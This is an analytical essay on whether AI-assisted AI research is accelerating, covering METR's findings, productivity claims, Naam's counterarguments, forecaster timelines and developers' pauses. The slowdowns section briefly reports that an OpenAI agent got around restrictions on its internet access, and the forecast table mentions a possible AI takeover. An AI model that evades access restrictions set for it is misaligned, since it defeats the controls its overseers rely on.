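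METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress within twelve months. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. METR's report is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than that it will keep speeding up.

### How much AI helps researchers

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR estimates. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little effort and because individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the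 company. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because people struggle to estimate such gains accurately.

Controlled trials avoid that problem but can suffer from selection bias. Using data from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers 20% slower. It began a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable. Many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do any of the work without AI. Those who expected the largest benefit were probably the most likely to stay away, which would make the measured speed-up too small.

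Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but The Decoder quotes the company as saying that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies that researchers' total output more than doubled, though he says some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

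Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else. If every project needs the two in fixed proportions, then even if writing code took no time, researchers could at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of useful code. Code could then rise eightfold only if the extra code was wasted. If researchers can instead substitute one kind of work for the other, output might be the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, would then multiply output by about 2.8.

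The calculation assumes that the new code is as valuable and as concise as the old. A commenter on Kwa's note reported that easier coding let a team test more product ideas but did not help it find good ones more often. Even if each researcher's output has doubled, a laboratory's progress may not have doubled, because researchers still compete for the same chips to run their experiments.

### Naam's case against an explosion

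Ramez Naam, a technology writer who forecast the fall in solar prices early, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), he argues that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Each round of improvement produces only about a tenth to a fifth of the further improvement needed to keep the process going. A loop of that strength would add 11% to 25% to the progress from other causes and then die out.

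That is hard to reconcile with METR's guess that AI accounts for most of a doubling, unless AI provides a single large gain that later models do not repeat. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam) attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its competitors, which would fit the lower estimate METR gets when it includes all developers.

Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If developers are paying more for each unit of progress, the trend depends more on their ability to keep raising money. METR ruled out faster growth only in training computation, so both findings could be right if developers also spent more on experiments, staff and running AI assistants. But AI speeds up research partly through those assistants, so an analysis of spending alone cannot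 separate AI's contribution from that of higher spending. Naam acknowledges that Imas and Garicano do not settle how much of the gain came from AI.

#### Success on real research tasks

Naam's second argument uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates by task length for January to July. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI extended its series in November.

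On Naam's reading, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's tasks imply about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long). The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the five-doubling gap between the OpenAI figure and the benchmark forecast arises because METR times skilled people who may be new to the project. An expert on that project might finish up to ten times as fast, and a tenfold difference would account for more than three of the five doublings.

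Badly specified requests can also widen the gap. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and says the uncertainty in this adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much. But it could change the length a great deal. In METR's formula, with the slope of 0.86 from the earlier example, a model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible, the model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and the measured 80% horizon falls to a fifth of what it would be if every request were possible. If 10% are impossible, it falls to less than half.

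For a forecaster, the size of the gap between benchmarks and real tasks matters less than whether it is growing. A constant gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so at a doubling time of four months, performance on real tasks would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

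But four months is a short record, and the tasks may have changed. As models improve, researchers are likely to give them harder work of the same length, which holds down the success rate even as ability rises. AI could also be speeding up the company's work a lot even if its horizons are short. METR heard that AI was helping Anthropic mainly as an assistant, and an assistant that often fails on long tasks can still save a researcher hours if the failures are easy to spot.

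### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters shortened several prominent timelines in response to METR's report. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, in 2027. One member, Eli Lifland, previously gave a median date of about 2030. The group's members put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. A second post by Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one METR found at only about 4%.

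A doubled pace does not by itself justify Lifland's revision. In November 2026, the middle of 2030 was a little over three and a half years away, so at twice the speed the same progress would take until about September 2028. A date in 2027 requires progress to accelerate further, or the remaining distance to be shorter than he had thought.

| Forecaster | Expectation | What has to continue |
|---|---|---|
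| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | AI-driven acceleration, with no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment | Very rapid progress soon, and possibly an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months | The current pace, unless developers pause |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Recent acceleration, which he considers a noisy signal |
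| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with research close to fully automated by the end of the year | The trend in Anthropic's internal data |
| Naam | Rapid progress without a sudden explosion | Diminishing returns and a weak feedback loop |
| Ord | Noticeable slowing from 2027 | The high cost of further reinforcement learning |

The forecasts in the first four rows depend heavily on data from one company and from the same few months, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among four independent forecasts would be. Naam and Ord rely on different mechanisms, so one could be wrong without the other being wrong. Naam concedes that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI progress.

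### Whether AI needs another discovery

Some sceptics think that current AI methods have a limit, however fast computation and data grow. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence and that researchers need a different approach.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander replies by pointing to his list of landmark discoveries from 2017, 2022 and 2024. If three such discoveries in nine years reflect a steady random rate, the chance of at least one more is 63% within three years and 81% within five. Needing another discovery is then a reason to expect some delay, but not necessarily a long one.

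The calculation treats all discoveries as interchangeable. LeCun could answer that the three on the list all improved language models, while the one he has in mind would replace those models. He could also point out that a list made in hindsight includes only the ideas that worked. Still, someone who expects a long plateau should explain why the next discovery will take much longer than the last few. That discovery should be harder to find if ideas get harder to find over time, and easier if AI systems can help look for it.

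### Slowdowns that companies choose

Developers could also choose to slow progress. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused other training and some uses of its most capable models after an agent, an AI system working on its own, got around restrictions on internet access. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

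Short pauses in training barely affect the curve. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves it about 8% below trend, well within the error of METR's measurements. A three-month pause leaves it about 41% below. If training then resumes at the old pace, capability grows as fast as before but reaches each level later by the length of the pause.

Delaying a release can look like saturation even if training continues. Anthropic's internal scores were rising by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay's reading of METR's chart. If the company held back its new models for six months, its best public score would fall 14.5 points behind its best internal score, almost as much as it used to gain in a year. An outside forecaster would see public scores level off, then jump when the models were released.

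A forecaster who sees progress slow needs to know whether developers also cut back on training, computation or releases. If they did, the slowdown is weak evidence of what the technology could have achieved. If inputs keep growing and unreleased models stop improving too, a technical limit becomes much more likely. Outsiders can rarely see unreleased models, so access like METR's may be needed to distinguish a technical limit from cutbacks by developers.
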